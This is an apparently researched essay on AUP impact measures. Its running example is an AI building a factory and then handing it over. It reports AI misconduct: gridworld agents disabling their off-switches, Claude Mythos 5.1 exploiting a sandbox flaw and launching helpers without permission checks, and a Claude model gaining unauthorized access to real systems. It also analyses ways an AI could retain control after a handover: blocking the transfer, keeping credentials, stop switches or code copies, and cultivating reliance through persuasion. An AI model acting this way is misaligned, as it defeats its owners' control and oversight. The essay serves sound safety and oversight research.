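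*Towards a New Impact Measure* lists among its open questions the problem that some plans with a low overall impact begin with high-impact steps. The post doesn't score the whole plan at once because such a penalty isn't dynamically consistent, so the AI would judge the same plan differently partway through. Before construction, "build, then hand over" scores 0.03. Once the factory stands, only "hand over" remains, and doing nothing now means keeping the factory, so the AI again faces a change of 0.27. Designers can avoid this by fixing the baseline at the world in which the AI never started, but a score for the finished plan still leaves out what happens if the plan stops halfway.

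The better remedy is to avoid the interval. If the owners hold the factory from the first brick, with their own staff at the gate and the controls, the AI never has the 0.80 and the gain of 0.30 never arises. Its average score climbs from 0.50 to 0.53 as the building goes up. A builder will probably have more access during the work than afterwards, and this matters less than one might expect. If the channel strength is 0.4 during construction and 0.1 after the AI leaves, and the machines stand idle throughout, the rise of 0.12 and the fall of 0.09 add up to 0.21, well below 0.57. (If the owners make bricks, the absolute change also picks up the bricks, as it did for the finished arrangement.)

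### Why a promise to hand over does not lower the score

Even if the AI intends to hand over the factory and says so before it starts, its score for building is still 0.30, because attainable scores don't depend on what the AI plans to do. An AI that wanted as many tiles as possible would break the promise and keep the factory.

What does lower the score is being unable to refuse. Let *r* be the chance that the AI could block the handover if it tried. Leaving aside any use of the factory before the handover date, the average gain from building is

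$$0.30r + 0.03(1-r) = 0.03 + 0.27r$$

An AI scores 0.30 if it could certainly refuse, 0.165 if it has an even chance of succeeding, and 0.03 if it would certainly fail. A contract helps only as far as somebody can enforce it against the AI.

The penalty also depends on whether the transfer requires the AI to act. If the AI has to sign something, doing nothing means keeping the factory, and signing incurs a penalty of 0.27. If the company takes possession on a fixed date unless something stops it, doing nothing means losing the factory, so standing aside incurs no penalty. Blocking the transfer then raises the AI's average score from 0.53 to 0.80. Because no goal's score falls, the change is 0.27 under the signed, absolute and increase-only sums.

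A reader of the 2018 post raised a similar case, asking whether the penalty would be larger for seizing control or for letting people put the AI in a box. Turner, commenting as TurnTrout, replied that seizing control would bring the larger penalty. Impact is relative to what happens if the AI does nothing, so if people would box the AI by default, it incurs a heavy penalty only for preventing them.

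### Waiting before comparing

The answer about the box holds only if the comparison extends far enough ahead. In the basic formula, "doing nothing" lasts a single step, after which the AI pursues goal *i* as well as it can. Turner and colleagues give the example of an AI that people will switch off unless it disables the switch within two steps. Its only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the AI stays on. If the AI disables the switch at the first step, the formula compares this with waiting one step and disabling it then, and the difference is 1. Comparing it with being switched off would instead give a difference of 1/(1 − γ), or 250 when γ is 0.996.

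The factory has the same problem if the chance to build stays open. Building today and building tomorrow differ by one day's use, so the average gain is about 0.0012 instead of 0.30. The handover can't be undone, so it still scores 0.27. A one-step comparison would therefore penalize the AI over 200 times as much for giving the factory away as for building it. It would also miss an AI that changes the locks a week before the handover date, since the AI could have changed them the next day instead.

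The remedy is a *rollout*. The AI predicts what would happen if it took the action and then did nothing for several steps, predicts what would happen if it did nothing throughout, and compares its attainable scores at the end of each:

$$\text{Penalty}_n(s,a) = \sum_i \left| \mathbb{E}\,V_i(s^{a}_{n}) - \mathbb{E}\,V_i(s^{\varnothing}_{n}) \right|$$

Here $V_i$ is the best attainable score on goal *i* from a state, $s^a_n$ is the state after action *a* followed by waiting until step *n*, and $s^\varnothing_n$ is the state after waiting throughout. If the rollout runs past the handover date, the AI holds the factory at the end if it changed the locks, and the owners hold it if the AI waited. The penalty is then 0.27, no matter how early the AI changes the locks.

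A long rollout hides something at the building step, though. It assumes that the AI waits while the owners take possession, so the result is 0.03 even if the AI could have stopped them. Suppose the date is 100 steps after construction and the AI can run the machines until then. The average gain from building depends on when we compare:

| When the scores are compared | AI could block the handover | AI could not |
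|---|---|---|
| Right after building | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| After the owners take possession | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Averaged over all waiting times | 0.12 | 0.05 |

The 0.12 at the top right comes from 100 steps of free use before an unavoidable transfer. With 10 steps, it would be 0.04. The bottom row follows Krakovna and colleagues, who compare the two rollouts at every future step because a comparison at a single moment misses later effects. They give later steps less weight. *Towards a New Impact Measure* suggests taking the larger of an immediate and a long-term penalty, to catch effects that fade while the AI waits. For the factory, this gives 0.30 if the AI could refuse the transfer and 0.12 if it couldn't.

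An AI scored with rollouts has a reason to time its work. In one of the 2018 test worlds, the agent had to reach its goal without running over a dog. It put off entering the dog's path until near the end of its plan, when waiting there would no longer count. Likewise, an AI whose rollouts last ten steps would do best to finish the factory within ten steps of the handover date. That seems desirable because it shortens the AI's time in control.

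Rollouts also need a sensible definition of "doing nothing". Krakovna and colleagues point out that a driver on a winding road who does nothing will crash, so an agent driving the car would get no penalty for spilling coffee in it. Similarly, if an AI is running a kiln that catches fire when left alone, doing nothing would destroy the factory, so the AI would get no penalty for damaging the machines inside. A better baseline for the holding period would be to keep the plant running as it is, but the designers have to specify that for each job.

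### What the 2019 experiments tested

Turner and colleagues tested these choices by changing them one at a time in their five gridworlds, called Options (the crate), Damage (the pacing human), Correction (the off-switch), Offset (the vase on the belt) and Interference (the pallet). They compared AUP with relative reachability, the earlier method that counts lost access to states, and with an ordinary learner with no penalty. Every agent except the ordinary learner and the model-free version of AUP planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its world. Only the ordinary learner failed Options and Damage, but the designs' results differed in the other three worlds.

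| Agent | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUP: stepwise baseline, absolute change, rollouts | pass | pass | pass |
| Model-free AUP: no rollouts | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP with starting-state baseline | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP with inaction baseline | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP counting only decreases | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability: inaction baseline, only decreases | fail | fail | pass |
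| No penalty | fail | pass | pass |

In Correction, the model-free agent disabled its off-switch because it compared only one step ahead, and Turner and colleagues give the same reason for the starting-state agent. The two agents that counted only decreases disabled the switch because staying on doesn't lower any score. In Offset, the agents with an inaction baseline rescued the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt. The vase would have broken if they had never acted, so they were penalized at every step it stayed intact. In Interference, the starting-state agent stopped a pallet already on its way to a person, because the pallet's arrival would have changed the world from its starting state.

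Turner and colleagues' results for the off-switch agree only partly with those of Krakovna and colleagues, whose agents left the switch alone whenever they used a starting-state baseline. The difference in penalty weights probably explains the disagreement. Krakovna and colleagues tried weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the best one for each world, whereas Turner and colleagues used 0.67 and found that their starting-state agent left the switch alone only at weights above 1.

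The handover step would carry no penalty if only increases in attainable utility counted, but none of the 2019 agents were scored that way. None of them handed anything over either, so the experiments support using the stepwise baseline to avoid sabotage and interference but didn't test the case where it penalizes giving up control.

### When undoing an action is the right thing to do

The stepwise baseline passed Offset because it never gives the AI a reason to undo its actions. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) argue in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* that this is sometimes a fault. In their example, an agent has to open its front door to go to the store, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent incurs the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterward. From then on, the baseline includes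 the broken vase, so closing the door gains the agent nothing. With an inaction baseline, the vase would still be intact, so closing the door would reduce the penalty.

Handing over a factory resembles closing the door. The AI had to gain some control over the site to build the factory, but that control was never the purpose of the job. Under the inaction baseline, the AI gains by giving up that control, because the recurring change falls from 0.30 to 0.03. It gains even more by demolishing the factory, which brings the change to zero.

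Krakovna and colleagues would prevent the demolition by giving the task reward in every state where the task is complete, instead of only once. Suppose the AI receives a reward of 1 for each step that a working factory stands, whoever runs it. With λ at 0.67 and the signed average, the AI now gets the highest net reward by handing the factory over, about 0.96 per step, compared with about 0.60 for keeping it and 0 for knocking it down.

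*Towards a New Impact Measure* objects that the further the real world drifts from the one in which the AI never acted, the more an agent with this baseline will try to preserve opportunities from that other world. This may be tolerable for a factory that takes a year to build, but it probably isn't for an AI that works for decades.

### Whether falls should count

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that penalizing increases in attainable utility looks odd, since nobody minds if the agent gets better at the goal its designers should have given it. They penalize increases so that people can still switch the agent off and correct it. An AI that blocks a default handover resembles one that avoids shutdown, and a penalty on decreases alone would miss both. It would also give the plan of building and then handing over a score of 0.27, all of it from the handover.

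In the comments on the 2018 post, Victoria Krakovna doubted that penalizing increases was a good idea, because it could make the agent settle for worse solutions than safety requires. The penalty does not distinguish between a shutdown button that is a supervisor's signal and one that is merely an obstacle. Similarly, on a building site, an AI that cuts through the owners' padlock incurs the same penalty as one that clears a fallen beam from the same doorway, if both gain the same access.

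By 2020 Turner wanted to drop the half of the penalty that applied to falls in attainable utility. The argument came late in the *Reframing Impact* sequence, after Turner had replaced the auxiliary goals with the assigned goal. An agent pursuing its assigned goal already has a reason not to damage its own prospects. Many cautious plans do lower those prospects, for example by using up a one-time opportunity, and Turner didn't want to discourage them. Delivering a factory is one such plan, because the AI can collect the reward only once. The new rule doesn't penalize the loss of that opportunity.

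The argument doesn't carry over directly to random auxiliary goals, because the AI isn't pursuing them and has no reason of its own to protect its scores on them. If designers keep such goals and stop penalizing falls in those scores, they need some other protection against broken vases. Measuring only the assigned goal creates a different problem for handovers. If that goal rewards the AI once for delivering a factory, secretly keeping control of the factory can't raise the AI's score any further, so the penalty wouldn't cover it.

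### Choosing a measurement for a handover

The most informative figure for judging a particular handover is the signed average comparing the finished plan with inaction, measured after the owners take possession. In the example it is 0.03, and it responds only to influence the AI still has. A second figure, measured right after construction, is also necessary for the holding period because it shows whether the AI could have refused. A value of 0.30 there means it could have, and 0.12 or less means it couldn't.

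The comparison should also cover everything the AI acquired while doing the job. Heitzig and Potham describe a robot that opens boxes of switches, each controlling some aspect of the world. To increase a person's power, it hands over the switches the person can use and keeps the rest, only because passing them on would delay opening the next box. More than half the switches in each box are useless to the person, so the robot ends up with more power than the person, which a score based only on the delivered switches would miss.

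The stepwise baseline works for a penalty that an AI will act on if the owners take possession on a fixed date without any action by the AI and the rollouts run past that date. The penalty for building is then the same whether the AI later complies or resists. Complying adds no further penalty and resisting adds 0.27, even if the penalty uses the absolute change and the owners make bricks.

Sometimes the AI has to carry out the transfer itself, for instance by revoking its own passwords. Designers can then penalize only increases in attainable utility, which at least removes the penalty for the handover. Alternatively, they can change the baseline action, which Overman and Bayati allow to be any conservative action, not just doing nothing. If the baseline is to hand over the factory, the AI receives no penalty for handing it over and a penalty of 0.27 for keeping it.

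## Access that outlasts the handover

The factory example assumed a channel strength of 0.1. In practice, the strength depends on what the AI can still reach, and the most direct channel is access to the asset itself. After the company moves in, the AI may still be able to run the machines or change how they work. If it delivered software instead, it may still be able to use a copy it kept.

### What has to change hands

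A *real transfer* is a handover after which the owners decide what the asset does and the AI can't undo this by itself. A signed deed doesn't guarantee that. Economists faced a similar problem in defining ownership of a machine, since contracts can assign many of the rights over it to other people. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, divided these rights into specific rights, which a contract lists, and *residual rights of control*, which cover everything else. Listing every possible decision in advance would cost too much, so contracts leave some out, and the owner is whoever has the right to make those decisions.

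In their example, a publisher hires a printer to produce a certain number of copies of a book, then learns that another print run would be profitable. The contract doesn't provide for one, so the owner of the printing press decides whether it happens.

We can ask the same thing about the factory. Suppose customers start asking for roof slates, a fourth product that the handover documents don't mention. If the company's engineers can refit a production line for slates without the AI's help or permission, the company has the residual rights. If the control software accepts only the four original settings, and only the AI can change the software, the AI has those rights regardless of the deed's terms.

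This standard still lets the AI keep some narrow rights. Grossman and Hart point out that a firm owns a machine it has pledged as collateral, even though it may need the lender's permission to sell it. Similarly, the company could let the AI read the kiln temperatures for warranty purposes. If the auxiliary goals are about the state of the world, a read-only feed doesn't by itself raise the scores the AI can attain.

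A right to log in "for maintenance only" is more dangerous, because somebody has to decide what counts as maintenance. Grossman and Hart describe a related difficulty when one firm buys another. The new owner can't make a binding promise to intervene only in certain cases, because residual rights are the powers nobody could specify beforehand.

Their account needs one adjustment because AUP measures only the power to choose how an asset is used, not the right to do so. In their model the owner has both, but an AI with an old password that still works has the power without the right. So the useful version of their question is who would *actually be able* to settle a matter that nobody had foreseen.

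Taking over the keys to a factory is easy, but the staff also need control of the software that turns an order for tiles into movements of the machines. If that software accepts updates over the internet, anyone who can issue an update can replace it, and so can change almost everything else in the factory. An AI that can still issue updates could reprogram the factory overnight, even if the company had changed the lock on every door.

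The operator's role is harder to hand over because it consists partly of knowledge. The company may hold every password and still depend on the AI because nobody else knows how to run the kilns. It could dismiss the AI, but the plant would stand idle. Giving the AI a new job title doesn't change this. Grossman and Hart treat employees and outside contractors alike when the firm supplies all the tools, because they look at who owns the tools rather than what the workers are called. By the same reasoning, an AI renamed from "builder" to "technical adviser" has handed over very little if it still works the same controls.

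For a codebase, the company needs the right to change the code in the repository, the shared store where programmers keep it. It also needs the deployment credentials, which are needed to put changed code into operation, and the running service, including the servers, the web address and the accounts used to pay for them. The AI may also have kept a copy of the code, and a factory has no real counterpart to such a copy.

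The company also has to close the accounts of any helper programs that the AI started. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions very rare cases in which the model launched helpers with permission checks disabled. It did so to finish the user's task, and an AI in a factory might plausibly leave a helper running for the same reason.

AI models sometimes use access that nobody meant to give them. During external testing, Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in its sandbox (a closed-off test environment) to read files outside it. Anthropic rates the incident as low in severity. The next version, Mythos 5.2, shows less of this behavior, according to Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The improvement matters to a company choosing a builder, but it wouldn't reduce the AUP penalty, which doesn't depend on what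 the AI intends. Two equally skilled models with the same leftover password get the same score, even if only one of them would ever use it.

### A stop switch is worth more than half the factory

An AI can lose most of its access and still keep much of its gain. Suppose the owners make bricks, and the AI keeps only a remote stop switch that they can't override. For each goal, the AI can get whichever has the higher value, bricks or an idle factory. The higher value averages 2/3, a gain of 0.167 over having no factory. This is more than half of the 0.30 the AI would gain from full control, and it equals the gain from a channel strength of 0.56. No goal's score falls, so the signed, absolute and increase-only changes are equal.

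If the AI can also switch production to tiles, it has three options and its gain is 0.25. Adding pipes brings the gain to the full 0.30. The first piece of control therefore adds the most to the gain. A company that ends remote operation but leaves a remote stop switch in place removes less than half of the AI's gain, which is easy to overlook at a handover because the switch seems minor compared with remote operation. A builder may have good reasons to want the switch, such as safety or making sure the customer pays. A manual restart that the AI can't block would remove nearly all of the remaining gain.

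### Access that ends on a fixed date

Builders often keep some access for a while to fix early faults. Suppose the AI can run the factory for *T* more steps and has no influence after that. It gains 0.30 per step on average during that time and nothing later. With discounting, the share of the full gain that it keeps is

$$\frac{\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t}{\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t} = 1-\gamma^T$$

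With γ at 0.996, 20 steps of access leave the AI with 7.7% of the full gain, or 0.023. With 250 steps, it keeps 63%, or 0.19. This puts temporary access on the same scale as a permanent channel, since 20 steps of full control are worth as much as a lasting channel strength of 0.077. If the AI also has a permanent channel of strength *p* once its access ends, the total gain is

$$0.30\left[1-(1-p)\,\gamma^T\right]$$

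which comes to 0.051 for 20 steps followed by a channel strength of 0.1.

Whether 20 steps counts as a short time depends on the discount factor. With γ at 0.9, the AI would keep 88% of the full gain. Turner and colleagues found a similar effect in their gridworlds, where low discount factors made the auxiliary scores so sensitive to the agent's immediate surroundings that just moving incurred a substantial penalty. A discount factor of 0.996 worked best in the crate world, but their games lasted at most 20 steps, so that result is a poor guide for a factory that will run for decades.

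With a discount factor γ of 0.996, the penalty also barely counts access that begins late. If the AI has no access for *D* steps and then has full control for good, its gain is $\gamma^D$ times the full gain. If each step is a day, a hidden account that opens after 1,000 days would add only about 0.005 to the AI's average score, even though the AI would control the factory from then on. Designers who worry about this need a discount factor much closer to 1, but Turner and colleagues found that performance fell as γ approached 1, because the agent needed more experience to learn its auxiliary scores.

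The formula for temporary access assumes that the AI's actions have no effect after its access ends. That is reasonable if the AI can only operate the machines. If it can alter them, it could use its last day to rewrite the control software so that the factory makes only tiles. *T* should then be the number of steps until the owners have undone the change. If the AI has access for 20 steps but could make a change that survives until step 250, its gain is 0.19 instead of 0.023. If it could make a change that the owners can never reverse, a single step of access is worth the full 0.30. On the day the AI's access ends, the company can guard against this by reinstalling the software from a version it has checked.

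An expiry date also means little if the AI can move it. With an even chance of making its 20 steps of access permanent, the AI gains 0.16. (This is the same kind of power as being able to refuse the handover in the first place.)

As with the handover itself, if the AI has to act to close a leftover account, the absolute change under the stepwise baseline penalizes the AI for closing it and not for keeping it. The company can reverse this by making every account expire unless a member of staff renews it.

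### Why a codebase is different

Grossman and Hart write that when one party buys the residual rights over an asset, another party loses them. This is true of a factory, where a production line that is making bricks for the company can't also make tiles for the AI. But the AI can give the company a program and keep an identical copy. If the AI promises to delete its copy, the company can't easily verify that it did, since finding no copy doesn't prove that none exists.

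How much the copy adds to the AI's score depends on how quickly the AI could replace it. Consider first the goals that the AI could pursue by running the code on its own machines. If it would take *k* steps to write the code again, an AI without a copy averages 0.5 for *k* steps and 0.8 from then on. An AI with a copy has 0.8 immediately. The copy is therefore worth

$$0.30\,(1-\gamma^k)$$

This formula is the same as the one for temporary access, except that it uses the time needed to rewrite the copy instead of the time until access ends. A copy that would take 20 steps to replace is worth 0.023, and one that would take 250 steps is worth 0.19.

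That time is falling. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models helped the company's engineers complete "otherwise-infeasible software migrations", and TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* reports that the new model has built an operating system from scratch. As models improve, keeping a copy of ordinary code will probably matter less to their attainable scores.

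The same reasoning lowers the score for publishing software. The earlier figure of 0.8 against 0.5 assumed that the AI had no other way to get the code. An AI that could write it in 20 steps already has an average score of 0.777 before it starts, so publishing the code adds only 0.023. Oddly, this means a more capable AI gets a smaller penalty for writing the same program. The factory is different because the AI needs somebody's money and permission to get land and machinery, however quickly it works.

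A copy doesn't give the AI control of the company's running service or of the people who use it. Grossman and Hart make a similar distinction between insurance agents employed by the insurer and independent agents. Both may sell the same policies, but only independent agents own their client lists and can decide what to do with them. For an online service, the equivalent of the client list is the user accounts, their data and the address they connect to.

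Other goals assign random values to what the live service does, with the same four settings as before. For these goals, an AI with only a copy still averages 0.5, because nothing it runs elsewhere changes what the company's users see. An AI that can deploy new code to the service averages 0.8. Writing code faster doesn't reduce this difference, because the AI can reproduce the program but not its users.

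But retained copies can still raise *p* for the live service. Programmers sometimes leave passwords in their code, and a copy that contains a working password gives the AI access to the service. The company should replace every password and key at the handover, which is more reliable than asking the AI to delete what it has.

A copy may also help the AI find security flaws in the running service. Pogorelec notes that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities in an Anthropic benchmark. The company running the service can use a model to look for flaws first. Pogorelec cites Mozilla's Brian Grinstead, who says each round of work with Claude models has left fewer and subtler bugs in the Firefox browser. But Mythos 5.2 also roughly doubled its predecessor's discovery figures there, so an inspection with this year's model may miss flaws that next year's could find in an old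 copy.

### What an assessor would check

An assessor can estimate *p* directly by looking for ways the AI could still access the assets. This is more practical than inferring *p* from the AUP penalty, because the noise from 30 random goals would hide several of the effects described here. For each failed check, the table gives the lasting channel strength that would produce the same average gain, assuming everything else is in order.

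| Check | How it might fail | Equivalent *p* | AI's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the owners replaced all operating, update and deployment credentials? | The AI can choose any setting, and nobody can override it | 1 | 0.30 |
| Have they reinstalled the control software from a version they checked? | The AI could leave a change that lasts until step 250 | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| Can they restart the plant if the AI stops it? | The AI has a stop switch that they can't override | 0.56 | 0.17 |
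| Does the AI's remaining access end without its consent? | It has an even chance of making 20 steps permanent | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| Does all access end on the day of the handover? | The AI can run the plant for 20 more steps | 0.08 | 0.023 |
| Has the AI kept a copy of the code? | It has one, which it could rewrite in 20 steps | 0.08, for its own use only | 0.023 |

The assessor should also disconnect the AI for a few weeks and see whether the staff can run every setting. If the staff can't, *p* depends on what the owners would do. They might shut the plant rather than let the AI choose what it makes, which would keep *p* low. If they would accept the AI's choice to keep the plant running, *p* could be as high as 1.

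Small failures add up, because an AI pursuing a goal could try one route after another. If the routes succeed or fail independently, with chances $p_1, p_2, \dots$, the combined channel strength is

$$p = 1-\prod_j (1-p_j)$$

Ten independent routes that each have a 1% chance of working give a *p* of about 0.096, so the channel strength of 0.1 in the factory example could come entirely from minor oversights. If the routes depend on the same weakness, *p* is closer to the chance that the most promising route works.

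Finally, the assessor can pick a setting at random, have a person or AI system try to impose it with whatever access the AI has left, and repeat this many times. About 30 independent failures in a row would show with 95% confidence that *p* is below 0.1, and about 300 would show that it is below 0.01. Whoever makes the attempts needs to be as skilled as the AI that built the factory and try as hard as they can, or the estimate will be too low.

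Closing every known account doesn't bring *p* to zero, because the AI may still be able to break in. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how a Claude model gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations. An AI's skill at breaking in is part of its channel strength, so the assessor should repeat the tests whenever a more capable version replaces the AI that built the factory.

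## Advice and persuasion after the handover

The AI can still talk to the people who run the factory after the owners change every lock and password. The company will probably want its advice on faults, orders and what to make next, and busy managers may do whatever it recommends. The transfer can still be real, because the owners make every decision. But this kind of influence is the hardest to remove, because there is no account to shut down and the advice may well be good.

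The AI could already persuade the managers before the factory existed, but the empty site stayed idle whatever they thought. Suppose they follow its advice one time in ten, both before and after construction, so the channel strength *p* stays at 0.1. Building the factory still raises the AI's average attainable score by 0.03, because the advice can now affect what the factory does. In general, building the factory adds 0.3*p* if *p* is unchanged.

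The figure also depends on the owners' other assets. Suppose the company already runs a four-setting factory, and each goal gives a separate random value to every combination of the two factories' settings. The AI's best combination is then worth 16/17 on average, compared with 4/5 for a single factory, so the second factory adds only about 0.14*p*. But if a well-built second factory makes the managers trust the AI more, they will also take more of its advice about the first.

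### Advice the owners would refuse

So far *p* has been a single number, as if the owners were equally likely to go along with anything. In practice they would take some suggestions and laugh at others. Let $p_i$ be the channel strength for goal *i*, and $g_i$ the amount that full control of the factory would add to the AI's attainable score on that goal. The AI's average gain is then

$$\mathbb{E}_i\left[p_i\,g_i\right]$$

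Suppose 5% of the auxiliary goals reward making some ordinary product, and the managers would agree to make it nine times in ten if the AI advised it. The other 95% reward something odd, such as firing the kilns empty every Tuesday, and don't otherwise depend on what the plant makes. The managers would agree to such a request one time in a hundred. If full control would add 0.3 on either kind of goal, the average channel strength is 0.0545 and the AI's gain is 0.016. That is about half the gain in the running example, even though this AI more or less decides what the factory produces.

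The result depends on most goals being indifferent between ordinary products, which they aren't in the original four-setting example. There, if the owners make bricks, would switch to tiles on the AI's advice nine times in ten, and would never agree to pipes or an idle plant, the AI gains 0.15, as much as from a uniform *p* of 0.5. Goals that assign random values to very detailed descriptions of the world are probably closer to indifferent, because the factory makes bricks in a huge number of those descriptions, and their average value is about the same as the average for tiles.

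An assessor should therefore estimate *p* separately for the decisions that the owners actually face, and not rely on the average.

### Reliance that grows with use

People also tend to rely on an adviser more as they get used to it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models this for an AI that can only give advice. Oberman's everyday example is a driver who checks an assistant's directions at first, stops checking because they are usually right, and a year later couldn't find the way alone.

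The model describes the situation at step *t* by a state $x_t$ and a *reliance* $\varepsilon_t$, the share of the person's behavior that follows the advice. The AI sends a message $m_t$. The chance that the situation next becomes some state *y* is then

$$\Pr(x_{t+1}=y) = (1-\varepsilon_t)\,P_{\text{own}}(y) + \varepsilon_t\,P_{\text{advice}}(y)$$

Here $P_{\text{own}}(y)$ is the chance of reaching *y* if the person ignores the message and acts on their own judgment, and $P_{\text{advice}}(y)$ is the chance if they follow its recommendation. If the factory's managers have a reliance of 0.1, they make their own choice nine times in ten and follow the AI's recommendation one time in ten. Reliance is the same as channel strength if the AI can recommend any setting and the managers treat all recommendations alike.

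The messages then change the reliance:

$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta(m_t)\,(1-\varepsilon_t)$$

A message with a high η, such as a flattering one, makes the person more reliant. Each such message has less effect than the one before, because it acts only on the share of behavior that doesn't yet follow the advice. Reliance fades at rate δ. If the AI keeps sending messages of the same strength, reliance settles at η/(η + δ), so a *p* of 0.1 could describe managers whose reliance fades nine times as fast as the AI builds it. If reliance doesn't fade at all, it approaches 1.

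Oberman measures the two parties' power differently. A person's power is what they can still *guarantee*. For any preferences *u*, the person picks the best plan they can, assuming the AI then sends the most harmful messages available:

$$W_u(x,\varepsilon) = \max_{\pi}\min_{\sigma} V_u^{\pi,\sigma}(x,\varepsilon)$$

where π is the person's plan, σ is the AI's way of choosing messages, and *V* is the resulting value. Reliance stays fixed in this calculation. The adviser's power is the furthest it could move the world from its default course. To compute it, Oberman compares how much discounted time the world spends in each combination of state and action, with and without the adviser, and takes the largest difference in probability.

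Suppose the owners care only about making bricks, and would make them every day if left alone. With a reliance of 0.1, they can guarantee bricks on 90% of days and the adviser's power is 0.1. Oberman proves that a person's guarantee never rises as reliance grows, whatever they want, as long as the AI can recommend anything they might have done anyway. The model leaves out the possibility that people use advice to form their own plans. A manager who hears "make tiles" might conclude that brick prices are about to fall, and sell the stock of bricks instead.

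The guarantee falls even if the AI only ever recommends what the owners were already going to do. They get all the bricks they want, but they couldn't resist if the AI's recommendations changed. AUP also ignores the AI's plans and treats such an adviser the same way.

### When it pays to build reliance

Oberman's adviser maximizes the approval users give its messages. Influence isn't its goal, but influence raises approval because people who rely on an adviser tend to rate the same answer more highly. In each round, the adviser can give a plain answer, which doesn't change users' reliance, or a *cultivating* message, which is slightly less useful but increases it.

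In the worked example, a cultivating message costs 0.1 of approval immediately and raises reliance from 0 to 0.01. Each unit of reliance adds one unit of approval per round, so the message earns back 0.01 in every later round. With a discount factor of 0.95, its total return over a session of τ rounds is

$$0.01\sum_{t=1}^{\tau-1} 0.95^t$$

This comes to 0.097 for fifteen rounds and 0.102 for sixteen. So the best policy is to give plain answers throughout a fifteen-round session, but to start a sixteen-round session by cultivating.

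The exact threshold depends on the numbers chosen. If the AI gave up half as much by cultivating reliance, doing so would benefit it in sessions of seven rounds. More generally, the same AI with the same reward can behave differently in a short relationship and a long one, so a test made of short conversations could miss the problem. If the session never ends and reliance doesn't fade, the adviser cultivates reliance for 64 rounds, reaches a level of 0.47, and gives plain answers from then on. With the discount factor of 0.996 used for the factory, it would cultivate reliance for 320 rounds and reach 0.96. That would be worth 0.29 to the AI, almost as much as keeping the factory.

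### What caps and resets repair

Checking before deployment that no single message can change people's behavior by more than their current reliance allows does not work as a safeguard. Oberman shows that every message passes this check, because the limit follows from the definition of reliance. Meanwhile, the messages increase people's reliance.

A *cap*, meaning a limit on reliance that the conversation can't change, is more useful. An example is a company rule that managers settle nine out of ten production decisions before they consult the AI. A cap of 0.1 would let owners who want bricks guarantee them on 90% of days indefinitely. The guarantee is weaker in more complicated settings. Oberman's general bound on the lost value is $\bar{\varepsilon}/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\bar{\varepsilon}$ is the cap. With γ at 0.996, this bound exceeds the most the owners could lose unless the cap is below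 0.004.

A cap on reliance doesn't undo what the AI has already brought about. Oberman's example has a good state and a bad state, and nobody can leave the bad one. In factory terms, suppose the AI recommends every month that the managers scrap the kilns, and they follow its advice one time in ten. After 20 months there is an 88% chance that the kilns are gone, even though reliance never exceeded 0.1.

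The same arithmetic applies to ordinary decisions if the managers stick with whatever they last agreed to. An AI that wants tiles can ask again every day until they say yes. If each request succeeds with chance ε, the lasting channel strength is

$$p = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}$$

which is 0.97 for an ε of 0.1. Even at one success in a hundred, it is 0.72. This probably overstates the danger, because managers who have refused fifty times have usually made up their minds and won't reconsider from scratch on the fifty-first. But it means that *p* should be the chance that the AI *ever* gets its way, allowing for delay, and not the chance that one conversation succeeds.

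A *reset* periodically ends the relationship and returns reliance to its starting level. With Oberman's numbers, a reset every fifteen rounds removes the AI's reason to cultivate reliance. It doesn't bring back the kilns or prevent an AI from cultivating reliance for some other reason. In fifteen rounds, such an AI could reach a reliance of 0.13, or 0.77 if each message were ten times as effective.

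Resets may also be harder to carry out in a factory than in a chat window. Deleting the AI's memory of the managers does not change their habits. Oberman allows for this by letting a trusting user start each session already somewhat reliant on the AI, but the reset then achieves less. And if the staff have forgotten how to plan production, neither a cap nor a reset will restore the skill.

### Objections to averaging over goals

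Oberman deliberately avoids Turner and colleagues' definition of power as an average over possible goals. One objection to that definition is that the average depends on how likely each goal is assumed to be, and a person has only one set of preferences. Thorstad (2024) makes a related complaint in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* about theorems that assume almost nothing about an AI's designers. We want to know what will happen given the goals that designers are likely to choose, but these theorems mostly describe an AI whose designers used no judgment.

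The objection has some force against AUP, as the goals about empty kilns show. But Oberman's reason applies better to the owners than to the AI. The owners' preferences are fairly stable, whereas designers use auxiliary goals because they don't know what the AI will end up pursuing.

Oberman also objects that averaging over goals counts luck as control. An agent that gets a high reward whatever it does has a high average optimal value, even though it controls nothing. AUP removes some of this luck by subtracting a baseline, but not all of it. Suppose the owners make bricks, the AI has no channel, and the designers happened to pick goals that value bricks at 0.7 on average and an idle site at 0.5. The signed average is then 0.2, nearly seven times what a one-in-ten channel adds. Drawing goals evenly avoids this, at least when there are many of them.

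Oberman's measure of the adviser's power needs no such draw, because it uses the largest change the adviser could make. However, it doesn't distinguish a small change from a disaster. A factory that makes tiles instead of bricks for a year counts the same as one that stands burnt out for a year, if the two outcomes are equally likely. The effect has the same direction under both approaches, since greater reliance also raises the AI's average attainable score.

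### Does AUP penalize growing reliance?

It does, but most of the penalty comes earlier than one might expect. An AI pursuing a goal could spend its time building reliance, so its attainable score reflects that possibility from the start. Suppose reliance starts at ε and never fades, and every message can both build it and recommend the setting the goal requires. The AI's average attainable score, once the owners have the factory, is

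$$0.8 - 0.3\,(1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma(1-\eta)}$$

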